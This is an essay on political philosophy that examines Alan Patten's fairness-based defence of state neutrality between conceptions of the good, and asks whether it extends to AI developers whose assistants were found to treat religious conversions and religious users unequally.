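# Alan Patten's fairness argument for neutrality, and whether it binds AI developers

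## The question, and what neutrality between ways of life means

Alan Patten, a political philosopher at Princeton University, uses an argument from fairness to defend the liberal idea that a state should be neutral between its citizens' rival views of how to live. He argues that a state owes its citizens a fair chance to pursue the way of life they actually value, and that it denies some of them that chance when its policies help one way of life more than another. Patten wrote about governments, but people of every religion and none now consult AI assistants run by private companies about faith, money, marriage and grief. It is an open question whether the same argument applies to those companies.

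Two people write to the same AI assistant. One is a lifelong atheist who feels drawn to the Catholic Church, and the other is a lifelong Catholic who feels drawn to atheism. Each asks what the assistant thinks. The atheist gets a warm reply that recommends books and suggests she visit a parish. The Catholic gets a warning about what he stands to lose, and advice to pray and see a priest first. Neither reply contains anything false, and neither user sees the other's. Still, the Catholic has had worse help with a request that differs only in which way he is thinking of converting. Has the company that built the assistant wronged him?

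The two users are invented, but *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this. The study used 14 religious categories, including atheism and agnosticism. For every ordered pair, a simulated user told a model that they had belonged to the first all their life, now felt drawn to the second, and wanted its thoughts. That made 182 requests for each of 20 models. GPT 5.4, one of the 20, scored every reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six human raters scored a sample of 28 replies and mostly agreed with it to within a point. All 20 models supported joining some religions more than leaving them, and the reverse for others. On average they favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The odds of a model supporting a move away from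 atheism were 103 percent higher than for a move away from Catholicism, and the odds of it supporting a move to atheism were 17 percent lower than for a move to Catholicism. When a simulated Catholic told Llama 4 Maverick that they felt drawn to agnosticism, the reply suggested working through the doubts with prayer and scripture.

The averages hide a good deal of disagreement between models. Grok 4.20 favoured atheism, while several others leaned against it. Israelsen and colleagues also do not call every asymmetry a bias. Some religions take no new members, and some ask a great deal of those who join, so a cautious reply may be accurate. That defence is more convincing for a warning about a demanding organisation than for telling a doubting Catholic to pray.

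Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, found unequal treatment in financial advice, where religion is less relevant. They used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to simulate 432 exchanges between an adviser and a client who wanted to buy shares, a house or life insurance, varying the religion of each party. Only 12 to 18 percent of the replies counted as unbiased, and clients with no religion often got advice phrased in terms of the adviser's faith. The study assessed wording and tone but not the substance of the advice, and some religious wording is unsurprising because most of the prompts stated somebody's religion. It is weaker evidence of worse help than the conversion study, though it suggests that the problem extends beyond questions about conversion.

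### The developer's hand in the answer

A developer has a great deal of influence over the model's reply. Without that influence, it could hardly have wronged the Catholic user. A language model first learns to predict an enormous body of text, which the developer selects. The developer then trains it further, either on many human judgments about which replies are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or on a written list of principles (constitutional AI). Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that people often mistake these methods for answers to the question of which norms an AI should follow. The methods only build norms into the model. Somebody still has to choose the norms, and the developer does so unless it hands the choice to others.

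*Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of whether assistants play down their makers' controversies, notes that xAI presents Grok as "politically neutral", while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models discusses influence on users mostly in connection with politics. Political neutrality is narrower than neutrality about how to live, and a company could achieve it without having thought about the broader kind.

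Default settings govern what an assistant does when the user has specified nothing. A developer can set some of them through a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Others come from training. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) put 150 personal and ethical questions to 27 models and found that the replies brought in religion less than surveyed people expected. The gap was wider for practical troubles such as grief, marriage and addiction than for abstract questions about death or meaning. The scoring was lenient, giving full credit for any mention of a religion, a practice or a religious leader. A default like this suits a user who wants secular advice but makes a religious user ask again for advice that includes religion.

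It is harder to say how much of the unequal treatment comes from the developer's later choices rather than the raw training text. In the conversion study, differences between models, and in how each model treated each religion, accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in scores. Israelsen and colleagues infer that training after the first stage plays a crucial role. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because companies also start from different text.

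A church newspaper recommends its own faith every week without wronging atheists, so influence is not in itself a wrong. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) take their definitions of political neutrality from writing about the state. They say in one sentence that the underlying principles also apply to private actors such as AI developers, then move on to techniques. That claim needs an argument, and the place to look for one is the long dispute about why states should be neutral.

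### Conceptions of the good and the neutral state

A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life worth living. It includes religious and moral convictions, cultural attachments and personal aims, so it covers both a Sikh's devotion and a cricketer's commitment to playing at weekends.

Perfectionism is the view that the state may promote worthwhile ways of life and discourage worthless ones. It builds on the ethical claim that some lives are objectively better than others. Many opponents of perfectionism grant this claim, at least for the sake of argument, but deny that it gives the state any licence to act on it. The state can pursue perfectionist policies without threatening anyone with prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that a government can subsidise valuable pursuits or create new ones. The argument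 for allowing this is that if some ways of life are better, one should, other things being equal, favour the institutions that help people lead them. Joseph Raz, the best-known perfectionist liberal, added that strict neutrality would endanger much that people cherish in their culture.

The opposing liberal idea is that the state should be neutral between conceptions of the good. Some supporters say that the state should not promote any view of the good without the consent of those it governs. Others ask only for a broad consensus in society, though one can reply that a state promoting one religion because of a firm consensus does not look neutral. A third group says that the state should not justify its actions by appealing to any view of the good on which reasonable people disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neutrality could, on a natural reading, allow the state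 to promote the good as long as it did so even-handedly. Most neutralists have wanted a stricter rule, under which the state does not promote the good at all. Patten's view is closer to the even-handed reading.

Patten sorts the existing theories by where they locate neutrality. On one view, neutrality of justification, a policy is neutral when the reasons for it involve no judgment about the worth of a particular conception of the good. Suppose a parliament makes one church official because its members believe that the church teaches the truth. That policy is not neutral on this view. But Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, asks about legislators who have no opinion on doctrine and want to use the majority religion's authority to increase citizens' respect for the state. Their policy counts as neutral because their reason concerns the strength of the state, even though citizens of other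 faiths live under the same official church as in the first case.

Neutrality of effects is the view that a policy is neutral when it leaves rival conceptions of the good equally successful relative to a baseline set of policies. Success can mean the number of adherents, or how easily adherents can live as they wish. Patten's example is the basic liberties. When the law lets people think and speak freely and leave their communities, dull and unpopular ways of life lose members whom a more coercive regime would have kept. Freedom of religion is therefore not neutral in this sense. Liberals do not conclude that it is unfair, or that the state should compensate the communities that lose members, so equal effects cannot be what they want from neutrality.

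The Catholic user objects to how much help he got, and neither definition fits that complaint very well. The company's reasons may have been neutral, since it's possible that nobody there ever formed an opinion about atheism, and he isn't complaining about how many followers atheism has. His complaint is closer to Patten's third option, neutrality of treatment, which concerns how far policies accommodate each conception of the good.

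### Why the usual argument is about coercion

Defences of state neutrality commonly start from the fact that laws carry penalties and citizens cannot opt out of them. Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, holds that respecting people as free and equal means justifying coercive laws to every member of the public. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, which goes on to argue against him, summarises his reasoning: coercing a person without moral justification is wrong, political power is unavoidably coercive, and so whatever the state does must be justified. This leads to neutrality because justifying a law to someone means giving her a reason she can accept. A law that rests on the truth of Catholicism gives an atheist no such reason, so lawmakers have to set aside their contested views of the good and argue from common ground. *A Political Liberal Interpretation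 of Liberal Neutrality* (2012), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, goes further and equates neutrality with public justification, so that a state is neutral when it uses only publicly justified coercion, however unequal the results. *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason* takes up a standing difficulty, which is that deeply illiberal people may reject the reasons a state would give for stopping them from violating others' rights.

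The argument has a gap even for states, since perfectionist policies such as an arts subsidy need not coerce anyone. The gap is much larger for companies. An AI developer cannot fine or imprison the Catholic user, who is free to stop using its product, try a competitor or talk to a friend. Steingrüber and Baum consider whether the need to prevent illegitimate coercion could justify giving the public a say in the norms that AI systems follow. The first item on their list of what such an argument must establish is that an AI's alignment, the fitting of its behaviour to chosen norms, can coerce its users. Perhaps it can in some circumstances, but that is a poor premise to start from.

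People can be treated unfairly without being coerced. A teacher of a voluntary evening class who spends the whole hour on half the students has forced nobody to enrol, but the neglected half still has grounds for complaint. If neutrality rests on roughly this kind of fairness, a developer might not be exempt just because it forces nobody to use its assistant. A fairness-based defence is therefore worth examining, although Patten built his for the state, which taxes people, and it is far from obvious that it fits a company.

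### Patten's writings on neutrality

Patten's published work on neutrality begins with *Liberal neutrality and language policy* (2003), an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. He later referred readers to it for the connection between neutrality and the rights of religious and cultural minorities.

Neutrality was out of fashion by 2012, when Patten's article appeared in the *Journal of Political Philosophy*. Theorists had taken it up in the 1970s and 1980s, but several had since softened their support, and the philosopher Richard Arneson had published what he called an "autopsy" of the idea. Patten thought the critics had refuted a version that was hard to defend. They treated neutrality as an absolute ban on perfectionist policy and took personal autonomy to be a leading reason for it. He recast it as a strong reason that other considerations can sometimes outweigh, and restored fairness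 as one of its grounds. He noted that early discussions had recognised the importance of fairness, but that later critics had largely lost sight of it.

*Equal Recognition* (2014) uses the principle to argue for the rights of cultural minorities. According to Boran's review, its central question is when the decline of a culture gives its members a complaint of justice. The fourth chapter sets out the theory of neutrality, the fifth makes the case for minority rights, and later chapters cover language rights, secession and immigration. Weinstock's review (2016) called the book the most significant systematic attempt of its kind since Will Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* some twenty years earlier, but doubted that neutrality could support the conclusions Patten draws from it.

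Patten later replied to two groups of critics. In the first reply, also titled *Equal Recognition* (Patten 2015), he tells four critics that his answer has the same general form for religion as for culture: people are entitled to a fair opportunity to pursue and realise the commitments they in fact hold, which he calls fair opportunity for self-determination. This matters for a case about conversion because it shows that he did not mean the argument only for languages and national minorities. In the second, *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy* (Patten 2017), he answers a larger group. In response to an example in which a state honours one religion symbolically without affecting anybody's opportunities, he concedes that neutrality needs further support, such as a value of fair access to the state's symbolic resources.

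From the 2012 article onward, Patten argues that the state owes neutrality to its citizens, and he tests the state's policies against that duty. He notes in a footnote that the fairness-based reason to be neutral does not apply in the same way to individuals. An AI developer is neither a government nor a private person, so extending the argument to developers goes beyond what Patten wrote. Anyone who attempts it has to work out which features of a state the argument relies on and whether the company behind an assistant shares them.

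## What Patten means by neutral treatment

A state that is neutral in Patten's sense gives rival conceptions of the good equal help and puts equal obstacles in their way. Its reasons for doing so don't matter, and the conceptions may still fare very differently. Patten reaches this idea by dividing policy-making into the state's intention, the policy it adopts, and the policy's effects. Neutrality of justification concerns the intention and neutrality of effects concerns the effects, but he thought other theorists had neglected the policy itself.

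Patten wanted a third conception of neutrality because he thought one of the existing two permits too much and the other forbids too much. Neutrality of justification permits a state church set up purely for social stability. A related test, neutrality of aim, forbids policies meant to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful, but it also permits such a church. Neutrality of effects rules out the church, but it also rules out the basic liberties and even a fair distribution of wealth, because such a distribution makes life harder for people with expensive tastes.

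Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, objects that the church example shows only that neutral reasons are not enough, and that a state might need neutral treatment as well. Patten has since conceded something close to this. The political theorist Chiara Cordelli asked him about a state whose laws treat every conception of the good equally but which defends those laws on theological grounds. Patten found the religious motive a little troubling, though not enough to abandon the laws, and accepted that one could add a separate principle against such motives.

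### Measuring what the state puts in

Patten holds that a state violates neutrality of treatment when its policies accommodate some conceptions of the good more than others. A policy accommodates a conception if one can expect the policy, together with other necessary inputs, to make that conception more successful. In his 2014 book, Patten added that the comparison is "relative to an appropriate baseline", a phrase that critics focused on.

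Patten argues that equal accommodation need not mean equal success, even though he defines accommodation as a tendency to produce success. If it did, his new conception would be the same as neutrality of effects. He illustrates the difference with a philanthropist who has money for two worthy projects. She could give each project whatever sum would bring the two as close as possible to equal success, or she could give each the same sum. These rules usually lead to different amounts. Money helps a project only because it tends to produce results, but one can count the money without waiting for the results. Patten made the same point earlier in *Political Theory and Language Policy* (2001), an article on official languages. He observed that a person with $100 to share among four people can respect them as equals by giving each $25, even if they end up with very different levels of well-being.

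Taxation is a clearer case of unequal accommodation. Suppose a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15 percent and the goods used in a rival one at 25 percent. The state may have no opinion about which way of life is better, so the policy could satisfy neutrality of justification, and the difference in tax may never cause anyone to switch. On Patten's account, the state still accommodates the second way of life less, whatever its reasons.

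In his other example, by contrast, equal treatment leads to unequal results. A local authority owns a field where it has always banned team sports. It lifts the ban and lets any group sign up to play any team sport. The town has many softball players but too few would-be cricketers for a proper game. The new policy therefore makes softball much easier to pursue but cricket hardly easier. Patten still counts the policy as neutral because the authority gave both groups the same right to use the field.

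### Staying out, serving everyone, or helping each

A state can comply with neutrality of treatment in three ways. In the simplest, which Patten calls privatization, the state makes general rules that apply to everybody and otherwise neither helps nor hinders the goods and activities that matter to particular ways of life. His examples are the basic liberties, the separation of church and state, and the use of markets to distribute goods. He regards this as the purest form of neutrality, but people with unusual tastes may still struggle to satisfy them, even if they start with a fair share of money.

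Governments sometimes depart from privatization when they don't need to. Patten (2015), in *Language and Distributive Justice*, imagines a state that taxes sports tickets but exempts those for professional football, baseball and basketball because they are "American pastimes". The exemption doesn't violate anyone's basic liberties, but a hockey fan would have good grounds to complain.

A state can also provide things that almost every way of life needs, which Patten calls generic entanglement. A city fire department that protects a synagogue gives some help to Judaism, but it gives the same help to mosques, bars and chess clubs, and all of them presumably value it. Schools and hospitals are less pure examples, since only a core of what they offer is useful to nearly everyone. A common school can stay within that core by teaching general knowledge and skills without teaching that any one way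 of life is right.

Other goods matter a great deal to some people and very little to the rest. If the state provides these, it has to give each group comparable help in the form that suits them. A town that builds a skateboard park should do its best to provide skating rinks, swimming pools and squash courts too. Patten calls this evenhandedness, a term he takes from the political theorist Joseph Carens. Giving every resident a voucher for any private sports club would instead be a generic benefit.

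Evenhandedness takes more judgment than the other two approaches. A town can be sure that it has given everyone the same fire service, but somebody has to decide whether a squash court is comparable to a skateboard park. Castiglione (2018) argues in *Beyond "basic liberal proceduralism"* that a state actively helping several ways of life needs to understand each of them from the inside, which requires some judgments of value. The state also has to consider how its help will affect people's ability to live as they wish, so intentions and effects come back into an account that was supposed to avoid them. Castiglione thinks this means that neutral treatment requires judgment about particular situations, not that it is unworkable.

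### Equal recognition

Language is the main case in which privatization fails. A state can cut its ties with every church, but its courts, schools and tax offices have to use some language. Will Kymlicka, a liberal defender of minority rights, concluded that the idea of a government being neutral between ethnic and national groups was "patently false". Patten replies that this would follow only if privatization were the only way to be neutral, since a state that has to support a language can support two.

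Patten compares a country that conducts all public business in the majority language with one that also offers schools, courts and services in the largest minority language. The minority language might decline in either country. The first government has helped only the majority language, so it can hardly tell minority speakers that their language lost a fair contest. The second can tell them that their language had comparable public support. Equal recognition is this kind of evenhandedness toward languages and cultures.

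Public services in a minority's language help people to understand officials, but Patten identifies two other interests that they serve. Many people take the use of their language as a sign of respect, and many want their language community to survive, which is more likely if parents can see that the language has a place in public life. A fully bilingual minority still has these two interests, so the common objection that its members speak the majority language anyway is not a good one.

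The number of languages is a harder problem, because no state can run its schools and courts in all the languages its residents speak. Patten thinks it is only superficially fair to recognise no minority language when the state cannot recognise them all, since a state that recognises only the majority language still includes one group and excludes the rest. He would allow a host country to ask immigrants to waive the few cultural rights that it cannot feasibly give to everyone, such as official status for their language. He calls this the most exploratory and speculative part of his book.

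### Where neutrality comes from and when it gives way

Patten treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, one that follows from something more basic. He derives it from fair opportunity for self-determination, which he admits is not a neutral value. He therefore avoids an objection to theories that make neutrality the foundation of political morality, which is that their starting point already contains contested values. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, argued that John Rawls's original position, an imagined standpoint for choosing principles of justice, presupposed a liberal and individualistic view of how to live. People often have partisan reasons for staying neutral. In Patten's example, the United States keeps out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden.

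Because Patten derives neutrality in this way, the state owes no neutral treatment to conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination. Someone who demanded it for such a conception would contradict himself by claiming that the state must both respect his fair opportunity and help him take the same opportunity from others. Patten makes a smaller exception for conceptions with so little value that their holders would be better off if those conceptions failed, even if nothing replaced them.

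Patten's argument also gives the state only a pro tanto reason to be neutral, which stronger reasons can outweigh. He points out that unequal treatment is only one way to deny people a fair opportunity. Leaving them without a fair share of resources is another, so the two concerns can compete. People also need to be able to ask whether their conception of the good is the right one, and it may matter that the conception they settle on is valuable. Neutrality is still not easy to set aside. Patten says that moderate costs, extra administrative work and vague national goals do not justify a state in refusing minority language rights.

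Cordelli also discusses a state that sends humanitarian aid through a religious organisation because that is the most effective way to deliver it. She considers the policy neutral, since the state has no preference for the religion. Patten says that the state has treated conceptions of the good unequally by giving resources to people with a particular religious view, but that it may have been right to do so on balance. His description has the practical advantage of giving the state a reason to share the work with a secular charity if one became just as effective. The state would have no such reason if it thought its policy was already neutral.

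### Equal spending or equal services

Equal help for two languages could mean that the state spends the same amount on each speaker, or that it offers the same services in each language. The choice hardly matters if the groups are about the same size, but it matters a great deal if one is small.

In an invented country of one million people, 950,000 speak the majority language and 50,000 speak a minority language. The government has $800 million a year for schools and universities. Schools cost $600 per resident in either language. A university costs $100 million regardless of how many people attend.

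| Rule | Majority group (950,000 people) | Minority group (50,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spending per person | $760 million, or $800 each: schools, a university and $90 million left over | $40 million, or $800 each: schools and $10 million left over |
| Equal services | $670 million, or about $705 each: schools and a university | $130 million, or $2,600 each: schools and a university |

Both rules give the minority its schools, because schools cost the same per head in a small group as in a large one. The rules differ on the university, which costs about $105 for each majority speaker and $2,000 for each minority speaker. Equal spending leaves the minority without a university, whereas under equal services the government provides one and pays for it by spending about $95 less on each majority speaker.

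Patten prefers equal spending per person. His argument draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who pictured a just distribution of resources as the result of an auction in which everybody starts with the same purchasing power. Dworkin accepted that some decisions cannot be left to actual markets, and thought public bodies making them should imitate a fair market as far as they can. A public library, for example, would consider both what its readers want and what the books cost. Patten applies this to language. If everyone has equal purchasing power and a widely spoken language costs less per head to support, a small group can afford less support than a large one.

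The political philosopher Helder De Schutter, who defends equal services, ridiculed the per-person rule by applying it to the multilingual sign outside the European Parliament. Slovene speakers are about 0.5 percent of the EU's population, so the rule would seem to require covering the Slovenian name 99.5 percent of the time. Patten replies that the rule divides resources, and that Slovene speakers' share can easily pay for their part of a sign. He expects little difference between the two rules for primary schools and basic health care, where costs per person are fairly flat once a group passes some minimum size. But for universities and specialist medicine, he finds De Schutter's position hard to believe, since it would seem to entitle the few German speakers in Belgium to a full range of services in German.

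De Schutter's deeper argument is that nobody chooses to be born into a small language group, so the state should compensate people for the disadvantage. Patten rejects this, for reasons that also come up in his dispute with Lippert-Rasmussen, discussed below. He adds that someone who took the argument seriously might not want equal services either, but prefer to give the majority language less than an equal share.

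Denise Réaume, a legal theorist, takes a position between the two. She accepts that numbers affect which services a group can have, so British Columbia need not build a French-language university for its tiny French-speaking minority. But she argues that once a government decides to offer a service in the minority language, that service must be as good as the majority's, even if it costs more per person. Patten says he fully agrees. To reconcile this with the per-person rule, he points out that Canada can count French speakers across the whole country, where they make up about a quarter of the population, rather than province by province. He also says his complete theory of language rights gives some weight to preserving languages, which supports applying the rule generously.

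The appeal to national numbers helps French speakers in Canada but does little for a language that is small everywhere. The appeal to preservation covers more groups, but it is a separate consideration, and by relying on it Patten comes close to admitting that equal spending per person is sometimes too harsh on its own. Réaume's position seems the most plausible of the three.

### The baseline problem

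The philanthropist gave each project the same sum, but under the per-person rule the majority language in the invented country gets nineteen times as much as the minority language. Both count as equal treatment, so it isn't obvious what equal treatment is. Lister raises this difficulty in two ways, asking what the state's policies should be compared with and how to measure accommodation.

Every policy affects people unequally compared with some alternative. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that a law against rape affects men and women differently compared with having no such law. Nobody thinks this makes the law unfair, because it has an independent justification. The baseline for comparison therefore cannot be a state that does nothing, and Patten agrees. His baseline is the set of policies that fair opportunity for self-determination requires. But he also derives neutrality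 from fair opportunity for self-determination, so Lister wonders whether the idea of neutrality could be dropped, leaving only equal treatment relative to that baseline.

Lister concludes that it could not, because the baseline policies can favour one group. Justice requires elections, for example, and elections take place in some language. Patten replies that equal treatment relative to this baseline is his view, whatever one calls it, with one correction. The state owes equal treatment to conceptions of the good because it owes a fair opportunity to the people who hold them. This also explains the nineteen-to-one ratio, since nineteen times as many people hold the majority's attachment and each of them has the same claim as a minority speaker.

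The argument still seems slightly circular, because fair opportunity requires neutral treatment and neutral treatment is defined by reference to fair opportunity. Patten's account of how he builds his argument suggests a way out. He starts with a standard package of liberal rights, including the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, which one can describe without mentioning neutrality. A state can deliver this package in different "formats", for example in one language or two. On this reading, neutrality comes in only after the package is defined, as a reason for the state to choose the format that accommodates more of its citizens.

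The problem of measurement is harder to solve. Lister considers whether a neutral state might look for policies that are equally distant from what each conception of the good prefers. He rejects the idea because some conceptions oppose religious freedom or equality between men and women, and a just state should not compromise with them. Equal inputs do not always work either. Suppose the philanthropist is choosing between two elementary schools that need money for extracurricular activities, one in a wealthy neighbourhood that can easily raise its own and one in a poor neighbourhood that will struggle to raise any. Giving both the same amount might not treat them equally in any sense that matters. Lister concludes that we need a theory of justice to decide which equalities count.

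Patten's correction deals with part of this. The schools differ in wealth, not in their conceptions of the good, and he assumes a background theory of justice that deals with wealth separately. In most places that background is missing, so counting inputs can mislead unless one also considers what people already have.

Lister also suggests that a perfectionist could accept that the state should treat conceptions of the good equally, but build a view of the good life into the baseline itself. If meaningful work is much more important to a good life than wealth is, the state might owe everyone a fair opportunity for meaningful work and be neutral about everything else. Patten replies that this baseline may leave people who care more about leisure than meaningful work with fewer resources and opportunities for the lives they want. He considers that unfair to them, whether or not they are mistaken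 about the value of work. His reply depends on the claim that people's actual aims matter even when they are poor ones, which the definition of neutral treatment cannot establish by itself.

### Neutrality of disposition

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen shares some of Patten's doubts about the older conceptions of neutrality but proposes a different replacement, neutrality of disposition. It allows a state to accommodate one conception of the good more than another as long as the state would do the same for the other if their situations were reversed. For example, a government could give extra support to a struggling minority culture if it would give the majority culture the same support in that position.

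Patten objects that this permits too much. The state church set up for social stability would again count as neutral, as long as the government would have chosen a different church if that one had been better for stability. A government that promoted Catholicism because it thought Catholicism true might also count as neutral, if it would promote another religion once it came to believe in that one instead. Patten compares such a government to a soccer referee who favours the losing team to make the match more exciting. Nobody would call the referee neutral, even though he would have favoured the other team if it had been losing.

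Lippert-Rasmussen could answer that only certain facts should count, so that a culture's difficulties justify extra help but a wish for excitement does not. Patten anticipates this answer and says that if the relevant facts are the ones that affect people's opportunities, the real disagreement is about luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unfair for people to be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks equal resources are unfair to someone born into a small or struggling culture, who can do less with them.

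Patten has replied to this line of thought with the stock example of Harold, who needs champagne to get the satisfaction that other people get from beer. Harold does not control the price of champagne, yet almost nobody thinks that the state should pay for it. Patten infers that if people are responsible for their preferences, they cannot demand compensation just because those preferences are expensive. He claims only that people can influence their attachments over a lifetime by trying other ways of living, not that they choose them directly. This is easier to accept about champagne than about a person's first language, and he concedes that it is hard to say anything very decisive on the point.

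### A defeasible neutrality of effects

Réaume also argues that Patten dismissed neutrality of effects too quickly. She agrees that a state should not guarantee equal success to every way of life regardless of the burden on other people. But she thinks it could presume in favour of equal success and abandon that presumption when the burden became excessive. If self-determination is what matters, she argues, the state should first acknowledge that a policy has limited somebody's self-determination and then weigh that against the burdens on others. Patten instead builds the limits into the claim itself by saying that people are entitled only to a fair opportunity. Réaume fears that governments using his approach will dismiss minority claims too early.

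Patten tried out Réaume's view while writing his book and gave it up for two reasons. One concerns a racist who wants to receive his public services in an all-white setting. On Réaume's approach, the racist has a claim that the state must weigh and then reject because of the burden on others. Patten thinks the racist has no claim to begin with. In his view, non-racist public services limit the racist's self-determination but don't deny him a fair opportunity for it, because the limit is necessary to protect other people's equal citizenship.

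The other reason comes from *Hobby Lobby*, a US Supreme Court case about a company whose owners objected on religious grounds to providing insurance that covered contraception. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, suggested that the government could pay for the coverage out of general taxation. The cost to each taxpayer would be tiny, so a presumption in favour of equal effects might support exempting the company. Patten thinks the exemption would be unfair even so, because it would excuse the company from paying its fair share towards women's health care.

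Réaume could add that unfairness of any kind defeats the presumption. Her view would then give the same answers as Patten's, but he argues that fair opportunity, rather than the presumption, would explain those answers. The example of the racist is the more persuasive of his two, since it does seem wrong to say that the state owes such a man even a hearing. The *Hobby Lobby* example will persuade only those who already agree with him about the company's fair share.

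## Why Patten thinks unequal treatment is unfair

Patten needs a separate argument that the state owes anyone neutral treatment, because defining neutral treatment does not show this. He starts from a rule about taxation in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and tests that rule on two invented policies about lacrosse.

### From a tax rule to neutrality

The argument has six steps.

1. People should pay for optional public goods in proportion to the benefit they receive. Rawls gives this rule, the benefit criterion, a limited job. In general, taxes should serve his two principles of justice, which cover basic liberties and the distribution of opportunities and wealth. Once a society satisfies those principles, some citizens may still want the government to provide extra things that the market supplies badly. Rawls would let them arrange this, as long as those who benefit also pay. Otherwise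 the tax system would make some people subsidise other people's tastes.

2. A lacrosse facility funded from general taxation breaks this rule. To put invented numbers on Patten's example, suppose the facility costs $200,000 and only 100 of a town's 1,000 taxpayers care about lacrosse. If everyone pays $200, people with no interest in the game pay $180,000 of the cost. Under the benefit criterion, the 100 enthusiasts would pay $2,000 each. The town has no plans to build anything comparable for anyone else, or to recover the money through user fees.

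3. The unfairness lies in what the other taxpayers lose. The town could tell them that anyone may use the facility, and that they too could take up lacrosse. That is true, so the town has not broken the principle that the law should be the same for everyone. But these people do not want to play lacrosse. They have other aims, and the town has taken money that they could have spent on them. Patten says they have an interest in self-determination, meaning an interest in being able to pursue and fulfil the conception of the good they actually hold.

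4. The benefit criterion does not cover every case of this kind. Suppose the town builds nothing but puts a special tax on lacrosse tickets and private lacrosse grounds, because enthusiasts will keep playing anyway. It spends the money on schools. Schools are not an optional good, so the criterion does not apply, yet it still seems unfair to make lacrosse enthusiasts carry this extra burden.

5. Fair opportunity for self-determination explains both cases. Every tax leaves people with less to spend on their aims, so having less is not always unfair. An income tax reduces people's resources regardless of what they value. The lacrosse tax falls only on people who pursue one activity, and that activity has no essential connection with justice. The lacrosse facility takes money from people with other aims to help that same activity.

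6. The explanation extends to unequal accommodation in general. A state that accommodates some conceptions of the good more than others denies a fair opportunity to the people who hold the disfavoured ones. It therefore has a pro tanto reason to be neutral.

The lacrosse tax is a good test because the town has a sensible reason for it. Economists often recommend taxing things that people will buy at almost any price, since such taxes change behaviour least. The tax still seems unfair, which suggests that the people who pay a tax can have a valid complaint even when the state has a good reason for it.

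Patten's last step generalises broadly from two examples about sport, and he calls it a hypothesis. He says a full defence would have to explain why self-determination matters and why fairness requires equal help rather than equal success.

### Why it matters what people actually want

Patten thinks the state should care whether people can pursue their aims, even foolish or mistaken ones, mainly because this affects their well-being. Valuable activities do not usually improve a person's life unless she sees some value in them. Someone who has to sit through concerts she finds tedious, for example, gains little from the quality of the music. Lister links this point to Ronald Dworkin's endorsement constraint, which generalises the old argument that forced worship is pointless. The standard way to help people is therefore to give them the means to pursue what they already value. Patten says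 "standard" rather than "necessary" because a state could in principle do more for someone by helping her to acquire better aims.

His other general reason is autonomy. Many people think it is good in itself for a person to direct her life by her own values, even if doing so makes her no better off. Patten treats self-determination as one part of autonomy.

Self-determination in Patten's sense requires less than the word suggests. Lister points out that someone who never questions her traditional family life, in a society that presses everyone to live that way, can have self-determination in full, because she is fulfilling the conception of the good that she holds. Eldar Sarajlić, a critic whom Patten answered in 2017, thought this too narrow a foundation. He argued that an autonomous person must also be able to examine and revise her aims, and to resist other people's attempts to control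 them. In his view, a theory that protects only the pursuit of existing aims gives powerful groups too much room to decide what those aims will be.

Patten replied that he had never equated self-determination with autonomy. In his book, he also calls for rights that let people reflect on their aims, democratic checks on elites who manipulate identities, and vigorous public argument about how to live. He assumes these conditions are in place and asks what else the state owes. This answers the charge that he ignored power, but it also limits where his theory applies. In the same reply, he says that probably no actual case fits all his simplifying assumptions. If a dominant group has already shaped what everyone else wants, treating people's present attachments equally may help preserve the result. Patten can say that the state should deal with the domination directly, but his theory offers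 little guidance on how to treat those attachments in the meantime.

Some aims also matter more than others. Being unable to practise her religion may deprive a person of what gives her life direction, which is a greater loss than being unable to play lacrosse. Patten gives extra weight to people's religious and moral outlooks, their views about art and beauty, their sexuality, friendships and family lives, and their cultures. He offers several explanations but doesn't claim to have a complete account. A commitment may be so central that losing it disrupts many of a person's other aims. She may experience it as non-negotiable, so giving it up would feel like breaking an obligation or betraying someone. Or the state's treatment of it may show whether she counts as a full member of society. Patten gives the example of a state that lets only opposite-sex couples marry. This policy restricts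 what gay and lesbian people can do and also sends a disparaging message about them.

Patten later ranked some of these commitments. Religion has the strongest claim to neutral treatment because it asserts authority over how believers should act. Culture ranks below religion but above most ordinary tastes. A state that denies people a fair opportunity to fulfil their religious commitments must therefore have a compelling purpose that it cannot achieve in a less burdensome way.

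The explanations do not match the list exactly. Lacrosse could be the centre of somebody's life, and many people who enjoy art could give it up without much disruption. Categories such as religion and family are probably best understood as rough guides to what matters most to people. A state needs such guides because it cannot examine each citizen's commitments separately.

### The people whom a perfectionist policy fails to convert

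A perfectionist could accept everything about the lacrosse cases and still reject Patten's argument for neutrality, since lacrosse is neither especially worthwhile nor worthless. If the state encourages people to take up a better way of life, those who do so enjoy the advantages that come with it, so on this view the burden disappears as people change. George Sher, a prominent critic of neutrality, argued along these lines.

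Patten replies that the same could be true of the lacrosse facility. If every taxpayer came to love the game, they would all get something for their money. But this is so unlikely that nobody thinks the possibility excuses the town. Perfectionist policies are more likely to change people's aims, since that is their purpose, but it is still very unlikely that one would succeed with everybody. Even if the state correctly judges which ways of life are better, as Patten grants for the sake of argument, some people will not respond, and they will pay for the policy without benefiting from it.

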